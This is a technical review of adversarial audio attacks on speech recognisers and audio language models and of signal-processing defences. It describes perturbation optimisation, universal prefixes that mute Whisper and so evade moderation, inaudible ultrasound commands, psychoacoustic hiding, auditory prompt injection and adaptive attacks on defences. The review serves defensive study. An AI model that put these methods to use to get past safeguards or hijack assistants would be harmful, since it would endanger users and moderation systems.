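# Signal processing and audio feature analysis as defences against adversarial speech

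## How audio models process speech and how adversarial speech exploits them

Adversarial speech is audio altered or constructed so that a machine transcribes it wrongly, drops its safeguards or follows an instruction the listener never gave. People in the room may hear an ordinary sentence or a second of static, while the speech recogniser, a model that turns speech into text, outputs a command or no text at all. Researchers have mounted such attacks on dictation software, voice assistants and, more recently, audio language models, which take sound as input directly and answer questions about it or act on it.

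Signal processing can defend a model without retraining it. These defences filter, compress or clean the audio, or compute measurements from it that separate attacks from ordinary speech. They need little computation and are easy to add to an existing model. How well they work depends on how the model processes a waveform and how much the attacker knows about the defence.

### From microphone to encoder

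A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals to produce samples. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser and a frequent target of adversarial speech, processes audio sampled 16,000 times a second. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced the model in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* and trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio, cut into 30-second segments. Each segment is 30 × 16,000 = 480,000 samples. A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and software usually divides by 32,768 so that the waveform runs from −1 to 1. At 16,000 samples a second, a recording can carry frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

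Raw samples are awkward input because the same vowel produces different numbers every time someone says it. Whisper's front end, the fixed calculation that comes before the neural network, converts the samples into a picture of energy over time. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen, 2026) describes the steps. The front end first cuts the clip into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. The documentation of Keras' *Whisper audio converter*, a software version of the same front end, gives these lengths as 400 and 160 samples. A 30-second clip has 480,000 samples, so it yields 480,000 / 160 = 3,000 windows, or frames. Shorter clips are padded to 30 seconds with silence at the end.

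The front end then fades the edges of each frame towards zero with a bell-shaped curve, the Hann window, because an abrupt cut would create tones that were never in the speech. A Fourier transform expresses the frame's 400 samples as a sum of pure tones at 201 frequencies, spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each tone has a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The sequence of these windowed transforms is called the short-time Fourier transform. The front end squares each strength to get a power and discards the phase.

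Human hearing separates low tones more finely than high ones, and the next step copies that. The front end adds up the 201 powers in 80 overlapping triangular bands whose centres sit at equal distances on the Mel scale. Ahadzi and colleagues define the scale as

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700),

with f in hertz. On this formula 1,000 Hz comes out at about 1,000 mel, 4,000 Hz at about 2,146 and 8,000 Hz at about 2,840. The lower half of the frequency range thus takes up about three-quarters of the scale, and gets about three-quarters of the bands. The model card for OpenAI's *Whisper* large-v3 gives 128 bands in place of 80, with the rest of the architecture nearly unchanged.

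Whisper then takes the base-10 logarithm of each band's energy and raises any value more than 8 below the clip's maximum to exactly 8 below it, which sets a floor 80 decibels under the loudest point. It adds 4 to each value and divides by 4, so that the values fall roughly between −1 and 1. A logarithm responds to ratios, so adding a faint sound with nine times the energy already in a quiet band raises that band's value as much as making a loud band ten times more energetic. An attacker can therefore change the spectrogram a good deal with faint additions wherever the speech is quiet, down to the 80-decibel floor.

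The result is a Mel spectrogram with 3,000 frames of 80 numbers, one per frequency band. That makes 240,000 numbers, or 384,000 if the model uses 128 bands. The calculation discards the phase and much of the fine frequency detail, so waveforms that sound different can produce nearly the same spectrogram.

Older recognisers, unlike Whisper, applied a cosine transform to the logarithmic band energies of each frame. They kept only the first dozen or so results, the Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the broad shape of the spectrum and leave out its fine detail. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes the classic pipeline, in which an acoustic model mapped such features to units of sound and a separate language model assembled likely words. MFCCs have since also served as inputs to classifiers that try to tell adversarial clips from clean ones.

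The encoder is the part of the network that turns the Mel spectrogram into internal vectors. It starts with two small convolution layers, the second of which moves forward two frames at a time, halving the sequence to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, then lets every position draw on information from every other. Whisper's decoder writes the text one token at a time. Most tokens are words or pieces of words, but special tokens with no spoken form mark the start of the transcript, the language, the task (transcribe or translate) and the end.

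Some recognisers work differently. Wav2vec 2.0, which recurs in the experiments, learns its own features from the raw waveform instead of using a Mel spectrogram. Liu and colleagues also describe recognisers that predict a symbol for each frame and sum over all possible alignments of the symbols with the text.

### Transcribing first, or giving the language model the sound

A voice assistant can use a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes speech and a language model reads only the transcript. This makes moderation simple, because a text filter can check the transcript before it reaches the language model. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which argues for a classifier that works on audio, lists three drawbacks. Transcribing with a small Whisper model and then running a text moderator takes about 250 to 320 milliseconds, long enough to notice in conversation. Recognition errors also carry over,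 so if the recogniser transcribes "transfer 1000" as "transfer 100", the moderator checks the wrong request. Finally, the transcript omits everything about the sound except the words, including whispering, signs of stress and traces of voice synthesis.

An audio language model has no transcript in the middle. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort these models by the way sound enters:

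- In a discrete-token design, a quantiser matches each stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a learned codebook and passes on the entry's number. The language model's vocabulary grows to include these numbers, so it handles sound and text alike as tokens.
- In a continuous design, a small network called an adapter projects the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. There is no rounding to a codebook.
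- A hybrid design feeds in both.

*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) describes a trade-off between compactness and precision. Tokens fit a language model without an adapter, while continuous features keep fine acoustic and temporal detail. According to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), models that listen and reply in text mostly use continuous features, and models that also generate speech mostly use tokens. For an attacker, the main difference is in calculating how a tiny change in the sound would change the output, which is the usual way to craft an attack. This calculation works through an adapter but not directly through a codebook, where a tiny change usually leaves the tokens the same. Chen and colleagues found a way around this problem, so a codebook alone does not prevent such attacks.

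A filter that reads transcripts therefore gives an audio language model weak protection. The filter checks text from a separate speech recogniser, while the model acts on its own encoding of the sound. An attacker needs only a clip that the recogniser transcribes as harmless text but the model encodes as a harmful instruction.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model and found that the two behave alike in most deployed uses. The literal transcript appeared in the speech models' intermediate layers, and the models depended on these text-like representations. The speech models' advantage on clean audio reversed by up to 7.6% when the noise was as strong as the speech. A transcript filter therefore probably covers most of what ordinary users say, but this gives limited assurance against attackers,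 because the comparison concerns typical inputs and attackers look for unusual ones.

### Perturbations

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to a sound. Write x for the original clip, y for its correct transcript, f for the recogniser and δ for the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as the clip, to be added sample by sample. Training a recogniser means lowering a quantity called the loss, L, which is large when the output is far from the correct transcript. The attacker runs the same machinery backwards:

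maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The limit ε caps the largest single change, which is called an ℓ∞ constraint. This version of the attack is untargeted. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces y with the false transcript they want and minimises the loss instead.

The standard method for solving the problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a small random perturbation and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each sample to raise the loss. The attacker then moves each sample a small step in that direction, resets any change larger than ε to ε (the projection), and repeats the process, often a hundred times or more. The attacker only has to be able to compute the model's gradients and needs no knowledge of phonetics.

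Common values of ε are small. If the waveform is scaled between −1 and 1, ε = 0.001 allows each 16-bit sample to change by up to about 33 of the 32,768 steps between silence and full scale. This limit equals 20 · log₁₀(0.001) = −60 decibels, so the perturbation stays at least 60 decibels below the loudest sound the recording can hold.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran a control experiment to test whether such a faint sound could do harm simply by being noise. They took 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and added either random noise or an optimised perturbation under the same limit. They scored the transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. With nothing added,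 the base-sized Whisper model scored 5.25% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 3.94%.

| Limit ε | Steps of a 16-bit sample | Below full scale | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, optimised | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 80 dB | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 33 | 60 dB | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 164 | 46 dB | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
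| 0.01 | 328 | 40 dB | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 655 | 34 dB | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

At ε = 0.001, random noise left Whisper's error rate at 5.2%, while the optimised perturbation raised it to 38.5%. The perturbation could be up to about 5 decibels stronger than the noise, because it can stay at the limit throughout while random noise spreads over the allowed range. That difference doesn't explain the result, since the table shows that noise at ε = 0.02 did less damage to both models than the optimised perturbation at ε = 0.0001, a limit 200 times lower. The harm comes from the structure of the perturbation, so a defence that changes the sound enough to break that structure might undo the attack while leaving the speech intelligible.

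The same experiment shows why ε should not be treated as a measure of danger or audibility. At ε = 0.001, the attack degraded Whisper far more than wav2vec 2.0. The clean clips scored 4.64 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived sound quality. The perturbed clips for Whisper scored 4.12 at ε = 0.001 and 1.59 at ε = 0.02, where a listener would notice the perturbation.

### Short prefixes that work on any speech

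Each perturbation in the table was made for one clip. A universal perturbation works on clips the attacker has never heard, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and use it on live speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a 0.64-second universal perturbation (10,240 samples) that plays before the speech starts. It stays under ε = 0.02 and resembles static. They optimised it to make Whisper output the end-of-transcript marker first. With this prefix, all eight Whisper versions tested returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of unseen clips, which otherwise yielded about 18 words on average. A random segment in the same position had no effect, which agrees with the noise control. The few failures were mostly long clips, and their transcripts still shrank by half or more.

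Adding this prefix to a hateful recording gets it past any moderation system that relies on Whisper's transcripts, because an empty transcript contains nothing to flag. Raina and colleagues also suggest a benign use for it, protecting private conversations from automatic transcription.

In a follow-up, *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used an audio prefix to override the task setting, so that a model set to transcribe French translated it into English. The attacker could change only the audio, not the setting. Under the tight limits of the muting attack, the share of English output reached 43%. It rose to 98% with a 5.12-second prefix and ε = 2.0, which is no limit for a waveform between −1 and 1. The attack tended to either work completely or fail completely on any single clip. Liu and colleagues then extended the idea to 13 recognisers from four families, including some that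 lack Whisper's special markers. Their untargeted prefixes raised the average word error rate to 118%, which can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

### What attackers want and what they know

The attacks described so far aim to produce a wrong transcript. Attacks on audio language models can have two other aims, which Chen and colleagues distinguish by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the model was trained to refuse. The user controls the whole input and has little need to hide anything. In an auditory prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in a recording, video or meeting that someone else's assistant will process. This attacker controls only the audio, cannot know what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing.

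Much adversarial speech contains no perturbation in the strict sense. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang et al., 2026) sorts spoken jailbreaks by the layer at which they intervene. Semantic attacks change the words, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a story. Acoustic attacks keep the request and change the accent, emotion, age or language of the voice. Signal-layer attacks edit the waveform, with an optimised perturbation or with ordinary effects such as reverberation. A fourth group manipulates the speech tokens or encoder outputs inside the model. In the paper's tests on ten open models, a plainly spoken harmful request succeeded 7.1% of the time. When the attacker could try many voicings and any one success counted, the rate rose to 45.8%. A defence that removes faint perturbations does not help against a request spoken in a different accent, because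 the request contains none.

Attackers also differ in what they know and can touch:

- A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads Whisper is in this position.
- An attacker with query access can only send inputs and look at what comes back. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish between systems that return scores for each possible output, which let the attacker tell whether a guess is getting warmer, and systems that return only the final answer.
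- A transfer attack starts from a model the attacker does hold and goes to one the attacker does not. It works best when the two are close relatives, as when a company publishes one version of a model and sells access to another.
- An over-the-air attack has to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Liu and colleagues report that prefixes which forced a chosen transcript 93.4% of the time as digital files still did so 89.5% of the time through the air.

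A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the type of attacker, because a digital file made for a different model is much easier to stop than a white-box attacker who can keep trying.

### Where a defence can act, and how to score it

A defender can intervene at four stages of an audio model's processing. Before the raw signal reaches the front end, the defender can filter, resample, compress or denoise the waveform, or add noise to it. At the feature stage, they can alter chosen Mel bands or train a classifier on MFCCs. While the model runs, they can monitor or adjust its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At the output, they can compare transcripts from two recognisers, or from the same clip before and after a transformation, and treat a large disagreement as a sign of attack. They can also add a separate guard classifier at any of these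 stages to block a clip outright.

Removing a perturbation and detecting one require different metrics. The natural measure for removal is word error rate on both attacked and clean speech, because a filter that disrupts the attack may also damage the words. For defences against jailbreaks and injections, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted.

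A system can lower its attack success rate by refusing every request, so Feng and colleagues also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. When they tested a cautionary system prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the benign refusal rate rose from 17.1% to 46.1%, which few users would accept.

A detector scores each clip and flags those above a threshold the operator picks. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless clip, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of attacks missed equals the percentage of harmless clips flagged. Both measures can make a detector look better than it is in practice when almost all real traffic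 is harmless. At an equal error rate of 5%, with one attack among every 1,000 clips, the operator gets about 50 false alarms for each attack caught.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many published defences look excellent when tested against attacks that predate them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Security engineers have long assumed such an attacker, because designs leak and attackers have time. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections in text. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. None of these defences handles audio, but the original tests were too weak, and tests of audio defences can have the same flaw.

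Adaptive attacks on signal processing rely largely on two techniques. One, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) called expectation over transformation, targets defences that rely on chance, such as adding random noise or picking a filter at random. The attacker maximises the average loss over many random draws of the transformation to find a perturbation that works under all of them. Suppose a defence picks filter A or filter B with equal probability, and an attack succeeds when it raises the loss by at least 6. A perturbation tuned to filter A alone might raise the loss by 10 under A and by 0 under B, an average of 5, and it works half the time. One that raises the loss by 7 under either filter has a higher average and works every time. The paper demonstrated the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a patterned shell. An image classifier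 labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in 2. Audio researchers average over simulated rooms and loudspeakers in the same way to prepare attacks that will be played over the air.

The other technique, the straight-through approximation, deals with defences that break the gradient. For example, a defence might round every sample to the nearest hundredth, so that 0.237 and 0.238 both become 0.24. Because a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The technique still applies the rounding, but treats it as the identity when computing gradients, because a rounded sample is nearly equal to the original. The attacker then gets the model's gradient at 0.24. If it points upwards, the attack gradually raises the sample from 0.237, and once the sample passes 0.245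 it rounds to 0.25 and the model's input changes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used both techniques against nine image-classifier defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of the defences appeared strong because their gradients were broken or unreliable. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

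An adaptive attack can be too weak. Treating a processing step as the identity is a crude approximation when the step is complicated, and Prescott and colleagues found that it made neural codecs, which compress speech through a series of learned codebooks, look like stronger defences than they were. One can also fairly argue that white-box adaptive tests are too demanding, since many real attackers will replay a file they found online. A defence that stops those attackers has some value, but it should not be called robust.

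Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest some checks on whether a defence was tested well. Attacks with only query access should not succeed more often than white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can. Raising ε by a large factor should raise the success rate. An attacker with no limit on ε can replace the whole clip, so an attack that still sometimes fails under those conditions is flawed.

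## Filters based on human hearing, from 2016

People and speech recognisers use different parts of a sound. A listener follows pitch, rhythm and the way one speech sound runs into the next, and hears nothing above about 20 kHz. A recogniser works from a coarse summary of each frame's spectrum and uses whatever in that summary helped it during training, audible or not. Early attacks on voice assistants exploited this difference. Later defences tried either to remove sound that only the machine uses or to detect the traces that such sound leaves.

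### Commands that sound like noise

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, built voice commands that phones recognised and most people could not understand. Their simpler attack needed no knowledge of the recogniser's internals. A program reduced a spoken command to its MFCCs and rebuilt a waveform from them, which kept what the recogniser measures but lost much of what a person needs to understand speech. The researchers played three commands to two phones from about three metres away, over background noise. The phones recognised 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while online workers understood 41% of the mangled commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied widely between commands. Mangling "OK Google" cut human understanding from 89% to 22% without reducing the phones' recognition, but 94% of workers understood the mangled "call 911",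 which the researchers had judged unintelligible.

A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, went further by constructing a sound from scratch, with as few frames per speech sound as Sphinx would accept. Sphinx recognised one such command 82 of the 100 times it was played from half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of these commands captured the meaning. When the researchers put such a clip between two spoken sentences, only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, and the rest evidently took it for noise.

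Carlini and colleagues doubted that a warning beep would protect users for long, because people learn to ignore alerts. Audio CAPTCHAs, which are meant to confirm that a human is present, were also weak because Google's speech recogniser solved more than half of them. Two defences that work on the sound itself looked more promising.

One filter discards a random share of the audio samples. A mangled command retains barely enough information for the recogniser, so losing a little more should make it fail, while ordinary speech has information to spare. In a test on 16,440 normal and 27,589 mangled commands, keeping 80% of the samples reduced the share of mangled commands that Google transcribed correctly from 41.74% to 7.49%, but accuracy on normal speech fell by 14.35%. Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping 92%, which reduced accuracy on normal speech by only 1.06%. At that setting, however,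 Google still transcribed 26.60% of the mangled commands correctly, almost two-thirds as many as without the filter.

The other defence was a classifier that computed the mean and standard deviation of a set of short-term audio features and used logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to separate mangled commands from normal ones. It caught 99.8% of the mangled commands and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the normal ones. Detection fell to 69.3% on 51 commands from the white-box attack, which the classifier had not seen in training. Making the commands a different way was enough to lower detection, even though nobody had yet tried to evade the classifier.

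According to the paper, an attacker might design commands that survive both defences, but the filter's randomness makes this harder because the attacker cannot know which samples it will remove. Expectation over transformation, published a year later, weakened that obstacle. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) also made hidden commands more portable in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. Their attacks did not require white-box knowledge of a model or a particular microphone and loudspeaker.

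### Commands sent as ultrasound

A burst of noise may still make someone look up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent commands that people could not hear at all. In a phone, the microphone's signal passes through an amplifier and an analogue low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above the audible range, before a converter samples it. Ultrasound ought to disappear at the filter. A command carried on ultrasound can get through because the microphone and amplifier are slightly non-linear, which means that their output contains a little of the input's square as well as the input:

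1. The attacker uses a recorded command, m(t), to vary the strength of a steady tone at a frequency f above 20 kHz, as AM radio does with a radio wave. The transmitted sound is s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft). If f is high enough, all its energy lies above the range of hearing.
2. The microphone outputs A · s(t) + B · s(t)², where B is small.
3. The square works out as s² = ½(1 + m)² · (1 + cos(4πft)). Its slowly varying part is ½ + m + ½m², which contains the command m at its original speech frequencies.
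4. The low-pass filter removes everything near f and 2f and lets this copy of the command through.

A 2 kHz tone on a 25 kHz carrier travels through the air only as 23, 25 and 27 kHz. Squaring this signal produces tones at the differences between those frequencies, so the microphone's output gains the message at 2 kHz and a fainter distortion tone at 4 kHz from the ½m² term.

A digital low-pass filter cannot stop this, because by the time software receives the samples, the command occupies the same frequencies as any other voice. A cut-off low enough to remove the command would also remove the user's speech.

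Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 devices with seven recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, and it worked on nearly all of them. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time against office noise, but 30% of the time against street noise. The attack in Song and Mittal's parallel work, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), worked on an Android phone from more than three metres away and on an Amazon Echo from more than two. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) lists the need for special ultrasonic transducers as a drawback of such attacks. Attacks at a distance do need them, but Zhang and colleagues also controlled the watch from two centimetres away with an ordinary smartphone's loudspeaker.

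The attack's success depended more on the audio hardware than on the recogniser, so the most direct defence is a better microphone. Zhang and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well, and they recommend designing microphones to suppress ultrasound. For existing microphones, they propose a circuit placed before the low-pass filter that would detect modulated ultrasound, recover the command and subtract it from the signal. Ordinary speech has no matching ultrasonic copy, so the circuit should leave it unchanged, but they give no measurements for this design.

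Software can only look for traces of the attack in the recovered command. Zhang and colleagues saw that recovered commands differed from genuine speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 15 features of the sound. It correctly labelled all 14 test clips, seven attacks and seven genuine recordings. This is very little evidence, because a detector that caught only 65% of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in twenty, and every clip was a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri".

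EarArray, a detector from 2021, compares sound levels across the microphones of a single device. Ultrasound loses strength faster than audible sound as it travels, so its level differs more between microphones. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy and found the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. These level differences are probably harder to fake than a pattern in the spectrum, because an attacker can clean up a recording but has much less control over how air absorbs ultrasound.

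The mechanism does not depend on what processes the samples afterwards. An audio language model behind a susceptible microphone would receive the same recovered command that Siri received in 2017, and could do more harm with it if it can send messages or make payments. It is less certain that the model would obey, because the recovered speech is distorted and models differ in how much distortion they tolerate. For robots that take spoken orders, the microphone is also a sensor. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list false sensor signals among the threats to robots in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, and warn that errors in perception carry through to planning and action.

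Recent attacks on language-model assistants bypass the microphone. Chen and colleagues put auditory prompt injections in recordings that the assistant processes. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an entirely digital channel, such as an upload or an internet call. A better microphone can't stop either attack. The attacker has to hide the instruction in frequencies that people can hear, because audio sampled 16,000 times a second can't carry ultrasound.

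### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

Attackers can hide adversarial changes to audio through psychoacoustic masking, in which one sound makes another inaudible. Even in silence, a sound must reach a certain level before anyone hears it, and that level is much higher for very low and very high tones than for those in between. A loud tone raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, so a 60-decibel tone at 1 kHz masks fainter tones around it. Loud sounds also mask quieter ones that follow within a few hundred milliseconds and, to a lesser extent, those just before. MP3 compression calculates these thresholds to identify sounds that can be discarded, and an attacker can use the same calculation to choose where to add sound.

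Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi with changes to the audio designed to be hard to hear. Kaldi is an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of word sequences. They computed the hearing thresholds used in MP3 compression for the original clip and made larger changes where the thresholds left more room. They also let the changes exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels. With up to 5,000 steps per clip, Kaldi transcribed exactly the attacker's sentence in between 91% and 98% of attempts.

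Staying strictly below the hearing thresholds was hard, evidently because speech leaves limited room for an inaudible command. The researchers measured word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so zero meant complete success. For speech clips, 1,000 steps brought the rate to 1.79% without any thresholds, 7.50% with a 30-decibel allowance and 128.93% with the thresholds strictly enforced.

Still, the perturbations had little effect on how well people understood the speech. Twenty-two listeners transcribed the original clips with an error rate of 12.59% and the attacked clips with 12.61%, and none made out a hidden command. But when people compared the versions in a separate test, they usually rated the original higher.

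Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built as a single neural network. They added a penalty for audibility to the usual targeted loss:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

Here y is the transcript the attacker wants, p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original clip at that frequency, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels adds nothing to the penalty and one of 46 adds 6. The attack starts from a perturbation found under an ordinary ε limit and then drops the limit, because a fairly strong change may be inaudible under a loud vowel while a weak one is noticeable in a pause.

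All 1,000 attacked clips were transcribed as exactly the chosen sentence. People who heard a single clip reported noise in 23% of the attacked clips and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For an earlier attack without masking, the figure was 66%. When people could compare both versions, they picked the clean clip as more natural 66% of the time, against the 50% expected from guessing.

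None of these perturbations worked in simulated rooms with echo. Qin and colleagues then optimised over many random rooms while keeping the masking penalty. This raised the success rate to about 50%, but 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for clean clips in the same test. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, built masking and simulated rooms into the attack from its first step instead of refining a finished perturbation.

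### Dompteur: forcing the attacker to be audible

Schönherr and colleagues also tried MP3 compression as a defence. It garbled the hidden command but did not restore the original words, because Kaldi had not been trained on compressed audio. They predicted that training it on such audio would only shift its vulnerability into the range that people hear. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) aimed for that shift, accepting that attacks on a recogniser will always exist and trying to make them audible.

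Dompteur (French for "tamer") changes Kaldi's input in two ways. The first is a psychoacoustic filter. Let S(n, k) be the level of the clip in frame n at frequency k, and H(n, k) the hearing threshold there, including masking. The filter keeps S(n, k) if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

and sets it to zero otherwise. The margin Φ, in decibels, controls how much goes. If the threshold is 30 decibels, a filter with Φ = 0 deletes a component at 25 and keeps one at 35. With Φ = 12 it deletes both, although people can hear a component at 35. The second change is a band-pass filter, which removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

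Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech, about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. An ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on normal recordings and 8.74% on filtered ones, so it had been using sound that people cannot hear. With Φ = 0, the retrained version had error rates of 6.10% on filtered recordings and 6.33% on unfiltered ones. Dompteur needs this retraining, unlike detectors such as WaveGuard, which transform the audio and compare transcripts from an unchanged recogniser.

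The band-pass filter alone lowered the error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%. Each figure is the best of three trained models on 333 test sentences, so this small gain may be luck, but the filter clearly did no harm. It achieved little as a defence. A white-box attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies, and 18 of 20 attacks still worked when the recogniser received only 300 to 5,000 Hz. Narrowing the band to 300–3,000 Hz left 11 of 20 working and raised the error rate to 6.40%. Newer attacks concentrate in that region anyway. Roh and colleagues measured 88.4% of their perturbation's energy below 4 kHz.

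To test the full system, Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of it and no limit on the size of the perturbation. The original attack with psychoacoustic hiding failed every time, as expected, because Dompteur removes the parts of the signal where that attack hides its perturbation. They then used an adaptive version, which computed gradients through both filters, to try to make the system transcribe 50 clips of about five seconds each as "send secret financial report", with four step sizes for each clip.

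The table gives the least noisy success for each clip. The last column is the average ratio of speech energy to perturbation energy over short segments, in decibels. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the energy of the perturbation, at 0 the same energy, and at −10 a tenth.

| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.80 dB |
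| Kaldi, psychoacoustic hiding | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels more noise. This is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62, so it applies to Φ = 12 and is based on two successful attacks. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only what people cannot hear, all 50 attacks succeeded with 5.35 decibels more noise than the hidden attack on Kaldi. Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting sound that people can hear, which makes recognition less accurate. At Φ = 14, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%.

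The failures at high Φ also need a cautious reading. By the check that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest, an unlimited attack that fails is a weak attack, since a plain recording of the target sentence would usually have worked. A possible reason is that this attack sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter has deleted a component, so the gradient doesn't reflect that making the component louder would bring it back. This affects more of the clip as Φ rises. A straight-through approximation might do better, and might also find quieter attacks at Φ = 12. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other attack strategies may succeed where theirs did not.

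Energy is only a rough guide to what people notice, so the researchers also ran a listening test with 355 online participants. Each rated six versions of a clip for quality on a scale from 0 to 100: the original, a deliberately noisier version, the hidden attack on Kaldi, and the adaptive attack on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. The clips included speech, music and birdsong. Which version people heard explained about 76% of the variation in ratings, and the result held for headphones and loudspeakers. For Φ = 12, the researchers chose the cleanest successful attacks, which made the test harder for their defence.

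The test supports the claim that attacks on Dompteur sound worse than hidden attacks on Kaldi. The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison includes the clean original and a version made to sound bad, and those two alone would produce a large effect. Participants also had the original to compare with and knew they were judging sound quality, unlike someone who overhears a video in the next room.

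### Changes that people hear and ignore

Even if Dompteur worked perfectly, it would guarantee only that the perturbation is loud enough to hear. The white-box commands of 2016 were already audible, yet most listeners did not recognize them as speech. A filter based on hearing thresholds is not designed to remove such sounds.

Music hides the perturbation better than noise does. With Φ = 6, the adaptive attack succeeded on 45 of 50 music clips, and the music had on average 16.03 decibels more energy than the perturbation. For speech at the same setting, the perturbation had more energy than the clip. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that the wide dynamic range of music inflates the music figure, and that the attacked music sounds about as distorted as the attacked speech. A listener who doesn't know the song may attribute the distortion to the style or to a poor recording.

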